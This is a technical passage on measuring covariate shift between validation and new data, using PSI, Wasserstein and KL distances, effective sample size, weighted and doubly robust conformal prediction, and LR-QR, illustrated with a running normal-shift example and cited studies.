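The population stability index (PSI) is the KL divergence of the binned data from P to Q plus that from Q to P, so swapping P and Q does not change it. By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher may mean the model needs rebuilding. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name and the cut-offs to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis, who used these values in an example without linking them to a sample size or a defined amount of change.

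If a normal covariate keeps its spread and its mean moves by δ standard deviations, the PSI without binning is δ². The cut-offs then correspond to shifts of 0.32 and 0.5 standard deviations, and the running example is exactly at the upper one. Binning lowers the PSI. In the running example, it is 0.24 with ten equal bins, 0.22 with five and 0.15 with two. Splitting bins further never lowers the true PSI, by the data processing inequality.

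Small samples raise the estimated PSI even when nothing has shifted. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, builds on a result of Yurdakul and Naranjo that, without any shift, nm/(n + m) times the PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, where n and m are the sample sizes and r is the number of bins. The average PSI without any shift is therefore about (r − 1)(1/n + 1/m). With ten bins and 100 cases in each sample, this average is 0.18, which counts as a "moderate" change, and the PSI exceeds 0.34 about one time in twenty. With 5,000 cases in each sample, the value exceeded one time in twenty falls to about 0.007. Ba also warns against a simpler formula that treats the share of validation cases in each bin as exact. With five bins and two samples of equal size, that formula produces false alarms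 31.5% of the time instead of 5%.

Potgieter and colleagues tested the upper PSI cut-off of 0.25 in simulations with known reference shares. With 50 new cases, ten bins and no shift, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples. When the true PSI was 0.1, it reached 0.25 in 55% of samples with 50 cases but only 0.03% with 500. They count the last figure as a failure to detect a moderate shift. It seems fairer to blame the cut-off, since the true PSI is well below 0.25 and the PSI of a large sample should be too. They propose instead that the user state the largest tolerable change in any bin's share, such as five percentage points, and test whether the actual change exceeds it. The critical value then depends on the number of cases and bins, but the user has to decide how much change is tolerable.

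If a bin is empty in one sample, the PSI is infinite. Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two and never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69). Haas and Sibbald offer a numerically stable variant of the PSI in *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator*. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a rare bin can dominate the PSI even if it isn't empty. This takes a large change, though. A bin that grows from 0.1% to 0.5% of cases adds only 0.006 to the PSI, while one that grows from 0.1% to 5% adds 0.19.

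*Measures Of Population Stability and Instability* (Tom, 2022) criticizes the population stability index (PSI) for ignoring the order of the bins. If all the patients in the youngest of ten equal age bins move to another bin, the PSI is the same whether they move to the next bin or the oldest one.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance does take order into account. It is the smallest average distance that cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a single covariate,

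W(P, Q) = ∫ |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)| dz,

which is the area between the two cumulative curves whose largest vertical gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If the samples are the same size, the user can sort both, pair the smallest value with the smallest and so on, and average the gaps. The result is in the covariate's own units, such as years of age. In the running example every case moves by 0.5, so the distance is 0.5. When only the standard deviation rises to 1.3, it is 0.24.

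Another weakness is that the distance depends on the covariates' units. Recording age in months instead of years multiplies it by 12, and with several covariates, the user's choice of scale determines which changes count as large. A few extreme cases can also have as much effect as a general shift, since moving 1% of cases by 50 standard deviations adds as much to the distance as moving every case by half a standard deviation.

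A small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee that the density ratio is moderate, or even that it exists. Suppose the validation data contain exact ages and the new data contain ages rounded to the nearest whole year. Rounding changes each age by at most six months, but almost no validation case has an age of exactly 60, so weighting cannot reproduce the new distribution. However, the distance stays finite when the two populations do not overlap, and can still show how far apart they are. It is hard to estimate with many covariates. The error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) with n cases and d covariates, so with ten covariates, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many cases.

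### KL and chi-squared divergence

Both divergences come directly from the density ratio, which in the running example is w(x) = exp(x/2 − 1/8). The KL divergence is the average of ln w over the new cases, whose mean is 0.5:

KL = E_Q[X/2 − 1/8] = 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125.

The chi-squared divergence is the average of w² over the validation cases, minus 1. Since exp(X) averages exp(1/2) under a standard normal distribution,

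χ² = E_P[exp(X − 1/4)] − 1 = exp(1/4) − 1 = 0.284.

With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat. A value of 0.125 means that each new case multiplies the odds in favour of Q over P by about 1.13 on average (exp(0.125), a geometric mean), so it takes about 24 cases to reach odds of 20 to 1. The chi-squared divergence has no unit. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, give a formula for any two normal distributions. If P is N(0, 1) and Q is N(δ, σ²), it becomes

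1 + χ² = exp(δ²/(2 − σ²)) / (σ√(2 − σ²)),

as long as σ² is below 2. Otherwise the divergence is infinite.

The table compares the running example with the change in spread that the mean difference missed.

| Measure | Mean rises by 0.5 | Standard deviation rises to 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised mean difference | 0.5 | 0 |
| PSI without binning | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.5 | 0.24 |
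| KL divergence | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.284 | 0.382 |

Only the chi-squared divergence is larger for the change in spread than for the change in mean. It squares the density ratio, which at x = 4 is 20 for the change in spread but 6.5 for the change in mean. Such ratios are a problem when weighting the validation cases, because a few cases will carry much of the total weight.

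Neither divergence takes account of distance. In the example with rounded ages, both are infinite although hardly anyone's recorded age has moved.

### From a classifier to a density ratio

In practice the user has samples rather than densities. The classifier that distinguishes validation cases from new ones can supply the missing ratio. Suppose its training data contain n validation cases and m new cases, and let g(x) be the probability that a case with covariates x is new. By Bayes' rule,

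g(x) = m q(x) / (m q(x) + n p(x)).

The odds g(x)/(1 − g(x)) are therefore (m/n)w(x), and rearranging gives

w(x) = (n/m) × g(x)/(1 − g(x)).

*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) uses this formula to compare borrowers from two periods. In the running example, with 5,000 validation cases and 1,000 new ones, the correct probability at x = 2 is 32%. The odds are 0.48, and multiplying by 5 gives the true ratio of 2.40. Logistic regression has the right form here because ln w is linear in x.

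The classifier's probabilities must be correct, which is a stricter requirement than ranking the cases correctly. With samples of equal size, a classifier that outputs 0.9 where the correct probability is 0.7 gives a density ratio of 9 instead of 2.3, even if its AUC is as high as possible.

To estimate the divergences, the user can proceed as follows:

1. Split both samples and fit the classifier on the first parts.
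2. Compute the estimated ratio ŵ for every held-out case, and divide by its average over the held-out validation cases, because the true ratio averages 1 there.
3. Average ln ŵ over the held-out new cases to estimate the KL divergence.
4. Average (ŵ − 1)² over the held-out validation cases to estimate the chi-squared divergence.

The same approach works for any f-divergence, by averaging f(ŵ) over the held-out validation cases. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) describes using it to compare generated text with human text. Averaging over the new cases often works too. For instance, E_P[w²] equals E_Q[w], so the average of ŵ over the new cases, minus 1, also estimates the chi-squared divergence. *f-divergence estimation and two-sample homogeneity test under semiparametric density-ratio models* (2010) derives how to combine the two samples so that the estimate has the smallest variance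 in large samples, provided the model for the ratio has the right form.

### Bias in small samples and many dimensions

If the user fits and evaluates on the same cases, the estimate is too high. Suppose there are 100 unrelated standard normal covariates, 500 cases on each side and no shift. The squared difference in sample means averages 1/500 + 1/500 = 0.004 per covariate, or 0.4 in total. The KL divergence formula halves this total, giving an estimate of 0.2 even though the true divergence is 0. This error is larger than the true divergence in the running example.

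Evaluating on held-out cases removes this inflation, but errors in ŵ then lower the estimate. If ŵ averages 1 under P, then ŵ(x)p(x) is the density of some distribution Q̂, and the average of ln ŵ over the new cases is

KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖Q̂).

The estimate is too low, on average, by the divergence between the true Q and the fitted one. It can be negative when there is little or no shift. Estimates of the chi-squared divergence are also unreliable because they depend on rare cases with very large ratios. Most samples contain too few of these cases and give a value that is too low, while an occasional sample gives one that is far too high. Underestimates are especially harmful if the user wants to use the divergence as the radius of a robustness set.

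Moderate samples are too small to certify a large divergence. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that no method valid for all distributions can guarantee, with high confidence, that the KL divergence exceeds ln N when it has only N cases from one of the two distributions. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the same limit when both distributions are known only through samples. With 5,000 validation cases, the limit is 8.5 nats. A sample of that size could miss a subgroup that makes up one in 5,000 of the validation population and has the same covariate distribution as the new cases. If such a subgroup exists, the density ratio of new to validation cases is never above 5,000, so the KL divergence is at most ln 5,000.

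Classifiers also estimate the density ratio poorly in this range. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) found in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* that the estimate was often severely wrong once the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats. In one test, they compared a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 to one with standard deviation 0.000001. The classifier had the right form and only one parameter to fit, but its estimate was still far off with 10,000 samples. When two samples are that easy to separate, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate even if it estimates the ratio poorly. Reducing the error by equal steps required exponentially larger samples.

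Small shifts in many covariates can add up to a large KL divergence. If d independent covariates each move by half a standard deviation, the divergence is 0.125d, which reaches 20 nats at 160 covariates. *Bounds on Lp errors in density ratio estimation via f-divergence loss functions* (2024) derives error bounds for density ratio estimates that depend on both the number of dimensions and the size of the ratio.

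Rhodes and colleagues propose building a chain of intermediate datasets between the two samples, estimating the density ratio between each pair of neighbours and multiplying the results. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that each classifier in the chain is trained on one region but used to estimate ratios in another, and proposes a single multi-class classifier instead. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed this mismatch but found that it did no harm in their experiments. Someone checking a validation result may not need such a precise estimate, because at 20 nats the validation cases are almost useless for representing the new ones.

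### Effective sample size

The effective sample size expresses a shift as a number of cases. If the validation cases have weights w_1, …, w_n, it is

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

To see why, suppose the user averages a quantity with variance v that is unrelated to the weights. The weighted average has variance v Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)², the same as a plain average of ESS cases. ESS is n when all the weights are equal and 1 when one case has all the weight.

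Dividing the top and bottom by n² gives n × (average weight)² / (average squared weight). In a large sample the average weight approaches 1 and the average squared weight approaches E_P[w²] = 1 + χ², so

ESS ≈ n / (1 + χ²).

In the running example, the effective sample size is 5,000/1.284 = 3,894, or 78% of the validation set. After weighting, the 5,000 cases are about as informative as 3,894 labelled cases from Q would be.

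*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) shows how quickly the effective sample size falls as covariates are added. If d independent normal covariates each shift by λ standard deviations, the effective sample size is a fraction exp(−dλ²) of the validation set. With shifts of half a standard deviation, it is 8% of the validation set, or 410 cases, for ten covariates and 34 cases for twenty.

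Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) describe the formula's limits in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*. It does not take into account the quantity being averaged, although the same weights can work well for one quantity and very badly for another. It also leaves out bias, and because it can never fall below 1, it cannot show that the weights have infinite variance. Suppose the new standard deviation is 1.5 and the mean is unchanged. The variance, 2.25, is above 2, so the chi-squared divergence is infinite and the effective share tends to zero as the sample grows. Yet a typical sample of 5,000 cases would give an effective sample size of a little over half that number, because it contains none of the extreme cases that make the variance infinite.

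More generally, a check computed from the weighted sample can mislead when the sample is missing important points. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), by Chatterjee and Diaconis, proves that the weighting will probably pass a common check based on estimated variance by the time the sample reaches a size that does not depend on the two distributions. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) uses the largest weights to estimate a number, k̂, that describes how heavy their tail is. If the true value is above 1/2, the variance is infinite and the effective sample size is unreliable. The true value is 0.56 in the example with standard deviation 1.5.

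The KL divergence also indicates how many cases weighting needs. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) recounts Chatterjee and Diaconis's result that weighting needs roughly exp(KL) cases to be accurate. If 100 covariates each move by half a standard deviation, the KL divergence is 12.5 and weighting needs about 270,000 cases. The requirement is trivial for the running example.

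### Shifts that a projection hides

Maia Polo and Vicente prove that, in the limit of large samples, using fewer covariates never lowers the effective sample size. But a higher value may only mean that the shift is no longer being measured. Suppose two covariates are independent and standard normal, and the mean of one rises by 0.5 while the mean of the other falls by 0.5. Their sum has the same distribution as before, so every measure applied to the sum shows no shift. For the pair, the KL divergence is 0.25, the chi-squared divergence is 0.65 and the effective sample size is 61% of n.

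This can easily happen if the projection is the model's own output. Du Pisanie and colleagues simulated a credit model in which two customer attributes changed but their effects on the average predicted risk of default largely cancelled out. Coverage can still change if the model's errors depend on the difference between the two attributes rather than their sum. Maia Polo and Vicente note that dropping a covariate can also turn covariate shift into conditional shift, as leaving out the contrast dose did in the tumour example.

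### Comparing the number with a baseline

A raw value is hard to interpret because it depends on the bins, the classifier, the number of covariates and the sample sizes. In one of Wang's simulations, the old and new covariates had identical distributions by construction, yet the classifier had an AUC of 0.644. Wang calls this close to the uninformative baseline of 0.5, but about 0.64 is also the best possible AUC in the running example, where the mean has moved by half a standard deviation. The classifier may have been scored on its own training data, or the samples may have been small. Either way, running the same procedure on data with no shift would have shown what AUC to expect.

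The simplest such baseline comes from splitting the validation set into random halves many times and computing the measure between them, which shows how large it is when nothing has changed. But the two samples must be the same sizes as in the real comparison. *Recursive Governance* (2026) simulated a monitor that compared the average embedding of 500 reference texts with that of the latest 100. A baseline from two halves of 250 led to false alarms about 90% of the time instead of 5%. The variance of the difference is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 in the baseline but 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in use. Random variation largely averaged out across the embeddings' 128 dimensions, so a 50% higher variance was enough to put most comparisons over the threshold. The paper fixed this by drawing 500 and 100 texts with replacement from the reference set, computing the distance between their average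 embeddings, and repeating this 1,000 times.

With 5,000 validation cases and 1,000 new ones, it is also reasonable to get a baseline by treating 1,000 random validation cases as new and comparing them with the other 4,000. If the measure uses a classifier, the user has to refit it for every split. For the ten-bin PSI, this baseline averages about 0.011 and exceeds 0.021 one time in twenty. The running example's PSI of about 0.24 is far higher. MMD also needs a baseline because its value depends on the kernel width.

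Random splits only show how much the measure varies by chance. Comparing past months with one another, or each of five hospitals with the other four, gives a more demanding baseline because it includes changes under which the model has performed adequately for years. A PSI of 0.24 is unremarkable if the PSI between ordinary months is often 0.2, but it deserves attention if that figure has never exceeded 0.03.

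There are usually few baselines. If six hospitals were exchangeable, the newest would still be the furthest from the others one time in six.

The baseline should also use the same grouping as the measurement. *REDNET-ML* (2026) describes a system for detecting the risk of harmful algal blooms along the coast of Oman. The PSI between the model's risk scores for 2025 and those for 2017–2024 was 1.4 to 5.2 at individual plants, but only about 0.79 when the plants were pooled, because differences between sites partly cancelled out. A single plant's PSI is best compared with how much that plant's scores varied between earlier years.

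## Reweighting the validation data by density ratio

A user who has estimated the density ratio w can correct the validation result by weighting each validation case by w(x). Under covariate shift, this corrects any average computed from labelled cases, such as an error rate, a mean squared error or the coverage of a prediction set.

### Estimating the loss on the new cases

Let L be the model's loss on a case, for example its squared error. By the change-of-measure identity, E_Q[L] = E_P[w(X)L], and the user can estimate the right-hand side from the n labelled validation cases:

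estimated loss under Q = Σ w(X_i)L_i / Σ w(X_i).

Because the formula divides by the sum of the weights, w only has to be right up to a constant factor.

Suppose that, in the running example, the model's errors at covariate value x are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation exp(x/4), so the model does worse as x rises. The mean squared error at x is then exp(x/2), which averages 1.13 over the validation cases and 1.45 over the new ones. The unweighted validation average therefore understates the loss on the new cases by 22%, while the weighted average is 1.45, apart from sampling error.

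### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani and colleagues apply the same weights to the scores in split conformal prediction. For a new case with covariates x, the procedure is:

1. Compute w(X_i) for every validation case and w(x) for the new case.
2. Divide each of these n + 1 numbers by their total, to get shares that add up to 1.
3. Attach each validation case's share to its score, and the new case's share to a score of infinity.
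4. Go through the scores from the smallest up, adding the shares, until the total reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold.

The new case's share of the weight is placed at a score of infinity because its actual score is unknown and could be the largest. If all the weights are equal, every share is 1/(n + 1) and the result is the ordinary threshold.

In the running example, the ordinary threshold is about 1.73 and covers only 86% of the new cases. The weighted threshold is about 1.97 and covers 90%. The new case's own weight hardly matters here, because at x = 2 it is 2.40 out of a total of about 5,000.

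If w is known, the weighted sets cover the new outcome with probability at least 1 − α, for any model, any score and any number of validation cases. The proof extends the ranking argument for ordinary conformal prediction. Suppose we see all n + 1 cases but don't know which one is new. If they all came from P, each would be equally likely to be the new one. If the new case comes from Q, the probability that it is case i is proportional to w(X_i), because putting case i in the new position multiplies the joint density by w(X_i). For example, if there are two cases with ratios 1 and 3, the second is the new one with probability 3/4. The new score is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 scores, with the shares from step 2 as probabilities, so it lies at or below their weighted quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Replacing the new score by infinity when computing the quantile does not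 change whether the actual new score lies at or below it.

In the airfoil experiment, ordinary intervals covered only 82.2% of the shifted cases, and weighting by the true ratio raised average coverage to 90.8%. Tibshirani and colleagues then used a classifier to estimate the ratio from the covariates. Logistic regression and random forests both gave 91.0% coverage, although random forests sometimes produced much longer intervals. The test was fairly easy because there were few covariates and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes.

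Coverage varied more from one split of the data to the next than it had without a shift. To find out why, the researchers ran ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data, with the number of validation cases reduced to the effective sample size. The spread of coverage was almost the same, so the smaller effective sample explained the extra variation.

The theorem describes an average over validation samples. For a single sample, Pournaderi shows that the possible shortfall in coverage shrinks with the square root of the number of validation cases and grows with the chi-squared divergence, and that both effects are intrinsic to the shift. In the running example, the standard deviation of coverage rises from 0.4 to about 0.6 percentage points. This is more than the 0.5 that the effective sample size of 3,894 would imply, because the heavily weighted cases are also the ones the model most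 often misses. Users who want a guarantee for their own sample can set a slightly higher target, and Pournaderi calculates how much higher.

*Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that scoring each outcome y by 1/f(y|x), where f(y|x) is the probability density of y at covariates x, gives the smallest valid sets on average. The density ratio affects the threshold but cancels out of the best ordering of outcomes, so the shift does not require a new score.

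### The cost of estimating the weights

In practice, the user has an estimate ŵ instead of w. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, consider patients who received a treatment and ask what would have happened to others if they had received it too. They treat this as a covariate shift between the two groups. If the user fits ŵ on separate data and scales it to average 1 under P, they prove that

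coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − ½E_P|ŵ(X) − w(X)|.

The last term is the total variation distance between Q and the distribution that the estimated weights represent. Without weighting (ŵ = 1 everywhere), this term becomes the distance between P and Q, as in Correia and Louizos's bound.

If the user in the running example estimates a shift of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to four points. With the errors assumed above, coverage falls by only 0.7 points, to 89.3%. Such a mistake is also unlikely, because with 5,000 validation cases and 1,000 new ones, the standard error of the estimated shift is about 0.035.

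According to *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), estimated weights can work better than the true ones if the density ratio has a known form with a few unknown parameters and the user fits it on the same validation covariates that they then weight. This is plausibly because the fitted weights also correct for chance imbalances in that validation sample.

The same paper shows that large ratios make the error in coverage shrink more slowly as the validation sample grows. If the variance of w is infinite, the error no longer shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. When the new cases have the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.5, halving the error takes nearly five times as many validation cases, instead of the usual four.

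### Many covariates

Cauchois and his co-authors doubted that weighting could work in high dimensions because w is hard to estimate there. But weighting can fail even with the true weights. The table shows what happens to the 5,000 validation cases if the covariates are independent and each shifts by half a standard deviation, as the one in the running example does. The standard deviations in the table are rough because they are calculated from the effective sample size alone.

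| Covariates | Effective sample size | Cases carrying half the weight | Standard deviation of coverage | New cases with an unlimited prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,894 | 1,543 | 0.5 points | 0% |
| 5 | 1,433 | 659 | 0.8 points | 0% |
| 10 | 410 | 285 | 1.5 points | 0.1% |
| 20 | 34 | 63 | 5.2 points | 4% |

With 20 covariates, the median weight is 0.08 and the largest is typically around 300. A threshold meant to cover 90% of the new cases could easily cover 85% or 95%.

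The last column comes from the new case's share of the weight. If that share is above 10%, the validation scores carry less than 90% of the weight, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible outcome. This preserves the coverage guarantee but makes the prediction sets for those cases uninformative.

Estimating the weights adds more error. Even if the user knows that only the means have changed and estimates each from 1,000 new cases, Lei and Candès's bound allows a loss of about six points with 20 covariates and a little over one point with one. A classifier that must also learn the form of the ratio will usually do worse.

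Having many covariates does not by itself make the effective sample size collapse. If only one of the 20 had shifted, the true weights would still leave 3,894 effective cases. But the user rarely knows which covariates to ignore.

Sometimes the user knows how the populations differ. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of predicting life expectancy from thousands of genetic measurements, where the populations differ only in ancestry. If people of the same ancestry have the same distribution of genetic measurements in both populations, the joint density ratio of ancestry and genetic measurements equals the density ratio of ancestry alone, which the user can estimate from the proportion of each ancestry group in the two populations. If a group makes up 40% of the validation cases and 60% of the new ones, its members get a weight of 1.5 and everyone else gets 0.67, which gives an effective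 sample size of 86% of the actual validation sample size.

### Clipping the weights

A common remedy is to clip the weights, replacing every weight above some limit with the limit. Tibshirani and colleagues had to do this because their random forests gave about 2% of cases a probability of exactly 1 of being new, which made their weights infinite. They kept the probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

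Clipping increases the effective sample size, but the weighted sample no longer represents Q. With 20 covariates and ratios clipped at 20, the effective sample size rises from 34 to about 440. But 41% of the new cases lie where the true ratio is above 20, and after clipping this region has only 19% of the weight. In the worst case, coverage could be 23 points below the target. If the model does badly where the ratios are largest, the clipped estimate will understate its errors on the new cases.

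The effective sample size is therefore a poor guide to where to set the limit. It is always largest when the limit is so low that all the weights are equal, which removes the correction. It seems more useful to try several limits and report how much the estimated loss or the threshold changes.

### Missing overlap

If some new cases lie where P has no density, no weights can make the validation cases represent them. Lei and Candès set the weight of such a new case to infinity, so its prediction set contains every outcome. An estimated loss doesn't reveal the problem, because the weighted average leaves those cases out. A classifier may not reveal it either, since logistic regression gives a finite ratio everywhere, even where there are no validation cases.

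The user can still get a bound by assuming that the model's expected loss changes gradually with x. University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, derives

E_Q[L] ≤ E_P[L] + K × W(P, Q),

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the covariate distributions and K is the most that the expected loss can change per unit of x. If W is 0.5 standard deviations and the expected loss changes by at most 0.2 per standard deviation, the average loss can rise by at most 0.1. No overlap is necessary, but the user has to choose K, and the validation cases contain no evidence about how the loss behaves beyond their own range.

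A more cautious option is to split the new cases into those that resemble the earlier data and those that do not. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) do this in *Rethinking external validation for the target population* for models that predict death after a heart-valve procedure. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each patient's data and then reconstructs them, on the patients used to develop the model. They treat a new patient as unfamiliar if the reconstruction error is large. In several settings, a model that did poorly overall did as well as expected on the familiar patients. In others, a model's average performance was acceptable even though it did poorly in a subgroup.

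They had outcomes for the new patients, so they could measure performance in each group directly. A user without outcomes could apply the weights only to the familiar group and report what share of the new patients falls outside it.

### Doubly robust estimates

Weighting uses the labelled cases only through their weights. The user can also fit a model ĥ(x) of the expected loss at each x to the labelled cases, and average its predictions over the new cases. This avoids large weights, but it is wrong if ĥ is wrong. A doubly robust estimate combines the two:

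estimated loss = average of ĥ(X) over the new cases + average of ŵ(X)(L − ĥ(X)) over the validation cases.

The second average uses the observed losses to correct ĥ. If h is the true expected loss, the error that remains in large samples is

E_P[(ŵ(X) − w(X))(h(X) − ĥ(X))].

This is zero if either ŵ or ĥ is right. If both are slightly wrong, their errors multiply, so two errors of around 10% leave an error of around 1%. The user can therefore fit both with flexible machine-learning methods, even though these methods converge too slowly for either estimate to be reliable alone.

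*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) tested this in simulations with 1,000 cases and ten covariates. The unadjusted validation loss was 12% too low. The doubly robust estimate was unbiased when at least one of the two models had the right form, and biased when both had the wrong form. When both models were flexible, the bias was 1.1%.

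They also evaluated a model that predicts a lung cancer diagnosis within six years. The labelled cases came from a screening trial with 25,825 participants, and they trained the model on half of them. The new population was all US adults eligible for screening, represented by 189 people from a national health survey that had not followed them up. The trial participants were more educated and less ethnically diverse.

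The loss was the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Weighting gave an estimate of 0.052 (standard error 0.0075), the doubly robust method gave 0.049 (0.0067), and averaging ĥ alone gave 0.049 (0.0049). All three were substantially higher than the unadjusted score. The true value for the national population is unknown, but when the researchers split the trial's data into two artificial populations, all three methods came close to the observed loss. Averaging ĥ had the smallest standard error, but it relies on ĥ having the right form.

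Prediction sets can be doubly robust too. Lei and Candès use a model to estimate a lower and an upper quantile of the outcome at each x, then widen or narrow the interval between them with weighted conformal prediction. If the quantiles are right, the interval already has 90% coverage at every x, so the threshold is about right whatever the weights are. Coverage is also right if the weights are right, even when the quantiles are badly off.

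Very large weights remain a problem for the doubly robust estimator because its correction term still depends on the few cases with most of the weight. The correction term varies less if ĥ already explains most of the loss.

### When the validation data lack some outcomes

So far, every validation case has had a label. In a hospital, a doctor may order a test only for patients who seem to need it, so the labelled patients are not typical of the validation population either. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both problems at once. Let D be 1 if a validation case has a label and 0 otherwise, and let π(x) be the probability of a label at covariates x. Then

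E_Q[L] = E_P[w(X) × (D/π(X)) × L].

A tested patient who had a 25% chance of being tested counts as four similar patients, and w then adjusts for the difference between the populations. Ulichney and Coston use the doubly robust version, which replaces L with L − ĥ(X) and adds the average of ĥ over the new cases. It requires that the decision to test depends only on recorded covariates, that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested, and that w is bounded.

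They tested the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions in the United States. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. In the main test, they used real covariates but simulated the outcomes and labels, so they knew the true error. About 30% of patients had labels, and older patients, who were at higher risk, became less and less likely to have one.

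Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. An estimator that corrected only for covariate shift overestimated the error at all three, and by more as labelling depended more on age. One that corrected only for missing labels was roughly unbiased only at the hospital where the population stayed the same. The differences in total error were less clear. Correcting only for covariate shift did about as well as their estimator at one hospital, and correcting only for missing labels did about as well at another. At the third, the uncertainty was too large to tell which estimator was best.

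The researchers then used real laboratory results for four conditions, which were available only for patients whose doctors had ordered the test. For a marker of heart strain, the new estimator gave a much higher error estimate at two of the hospitals than the unadjusted figure or the correction for missing labels alone. Ulichney and Coston conclude that the other methods underestimated the error. They may be right, but this can't be confirmed from these data because no one has outcomes for the untested patients. In further simulations, all the estimators became biased when an unrecorded factor affected both testing and outcomes, or when the relation between covariates and outcomes changed.

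### Likelihood-ratio regularised quantile regression

Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, offer a way to adapt prediction sets without estimating w at every point. The method, LR-QR, depends on a property of the squared distance between w and any function h of the covariates. Expanding the square gives

E_P[(h − w)²] = E_P[h²] − 2E_P[wh] + E_P[w²].

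By the change-of-measure identity, E_P[wh] equals E_Q[h], so

E_P[(h − w)²] = E_P[h²] − 2E_Q[h] + E_P[w²].

The last term is the same for every h, so the user can find out which of two functions is closer to w using only the average of h² over the validation covariates and the average of h over the new covariates. Both are ordinary averages, which the user can estimate well in any number of dimensions.

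For functions of the form a + bx in the running example, the first two terms sum to a² + b² − 2(a + 0.5b), which is smallest at a = 1 and b = 0.5. The straight line closest to the density ratio is therefore 1 + x/2. Finding it required only the mean and variance of x in the validation data and the mean of x in the new data.

LR-QR uses a threshold h(x) that can vary with x, and the prediction set contains every outcome y with s(x, y) ≤ h(x). It fits h with the pinball loss, which is 1 − α for each unit the threshold is below the score and α for each unit it is above. With a target of 90%, the loss for a threshold that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount, and the best constant threshold is the 90% quantile of the scores.

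To see how this relates to coverage under Q, suppose that h minimises the average pinball loss over some class of functions. Moving h slightly in the direction of another function g in the class cannot then reduce the loss, so

E_P[g(X)(1{S ≤ h(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0,

where S is the score and 1{S ≤ h(X)} is 1 if the set covers the outcome and 0 otherwise. If g could be w itself, this equation would say that coverage under Q is exactly 1 − α. A very large class would contain something close to w, but fitting it to a limited number of labelled cases would lead to overfitting.

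Joshi and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls h towards the shape of w:

E_P[pinball loss of h] + λ(E_P[β²h²] − 2E_Q[βh]).

By the expansion above, the part in brackets is E_P[(βh − w)²] minus a constant. The method fits the factor β along with h because h is in the units of the score, while w averages 1. The number λ controls the strength of the penalty. The method computes the pinball loss on the labelled validation cases, the average of h² on a separate set of validation covariates, and the average of h on the new covariates.

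### The coverage bound of LR-QR

Let w_H be the function in the class that is closest to w. With unlimited data, and a class that consists of all linear combinations of some chosen features, Joshi and colleagues prove that

coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − √E_P[(w − w_H)²].

If the class contains w, coverage is at least 1 − α. With finite samples and λ held fixed, the bound falls by terms that shrink in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample sizes, so halving those terms takes sixteen times as many cases. The bound also rises by a nonnegative term that grows with λ, because the penalty tends to raise the threshold.

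For the straight line in the running example, the mean squared distance is 1.284 − 1.25 = 0.034. Its square root is 0.18, so the bound guarantees only 72% coverage. With 20 covariates, the closest linear function is 1 plus half the sum of the covariates, and the square root is about 12. The bound then guarantees nothing, since coverage can never fall by more than 100 points. LR-QR avoids the estimation problem by looking for w in a smaller class of functions, but its guarantee is useful only if w is close to that class. The user cannot easily check this, because the distance includes E_P[w²], which is hard to estimate when the shift is large.

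### How LR-QR did in experiments

The main test used RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells from 51 laboratory experiments. The task is to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells received. Lighting and cell appearance vary between experiments, but Joshi and colleagues assume that the relation between image and treatment stays the same. They took a neural network trained on 37 of the experiments and treated each of the other 14 in turn as the new population, with the remaining 13 as validation data. They used half the images from the new experiment as unlabelled covariates and the other half for testing. For LR-QR, h was a linear function of the features in the network's representation layer. For weighted conformal prediction, they estimated w by logistic regression on the same features.

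The table shows how far coverage was from 90% on average, counting deviations in both directions.

| Method | Mean deviation from 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| LR-QR | 1.56 points |
| Doubly robust conformal prediction | 2.62 points |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 4.03 points |
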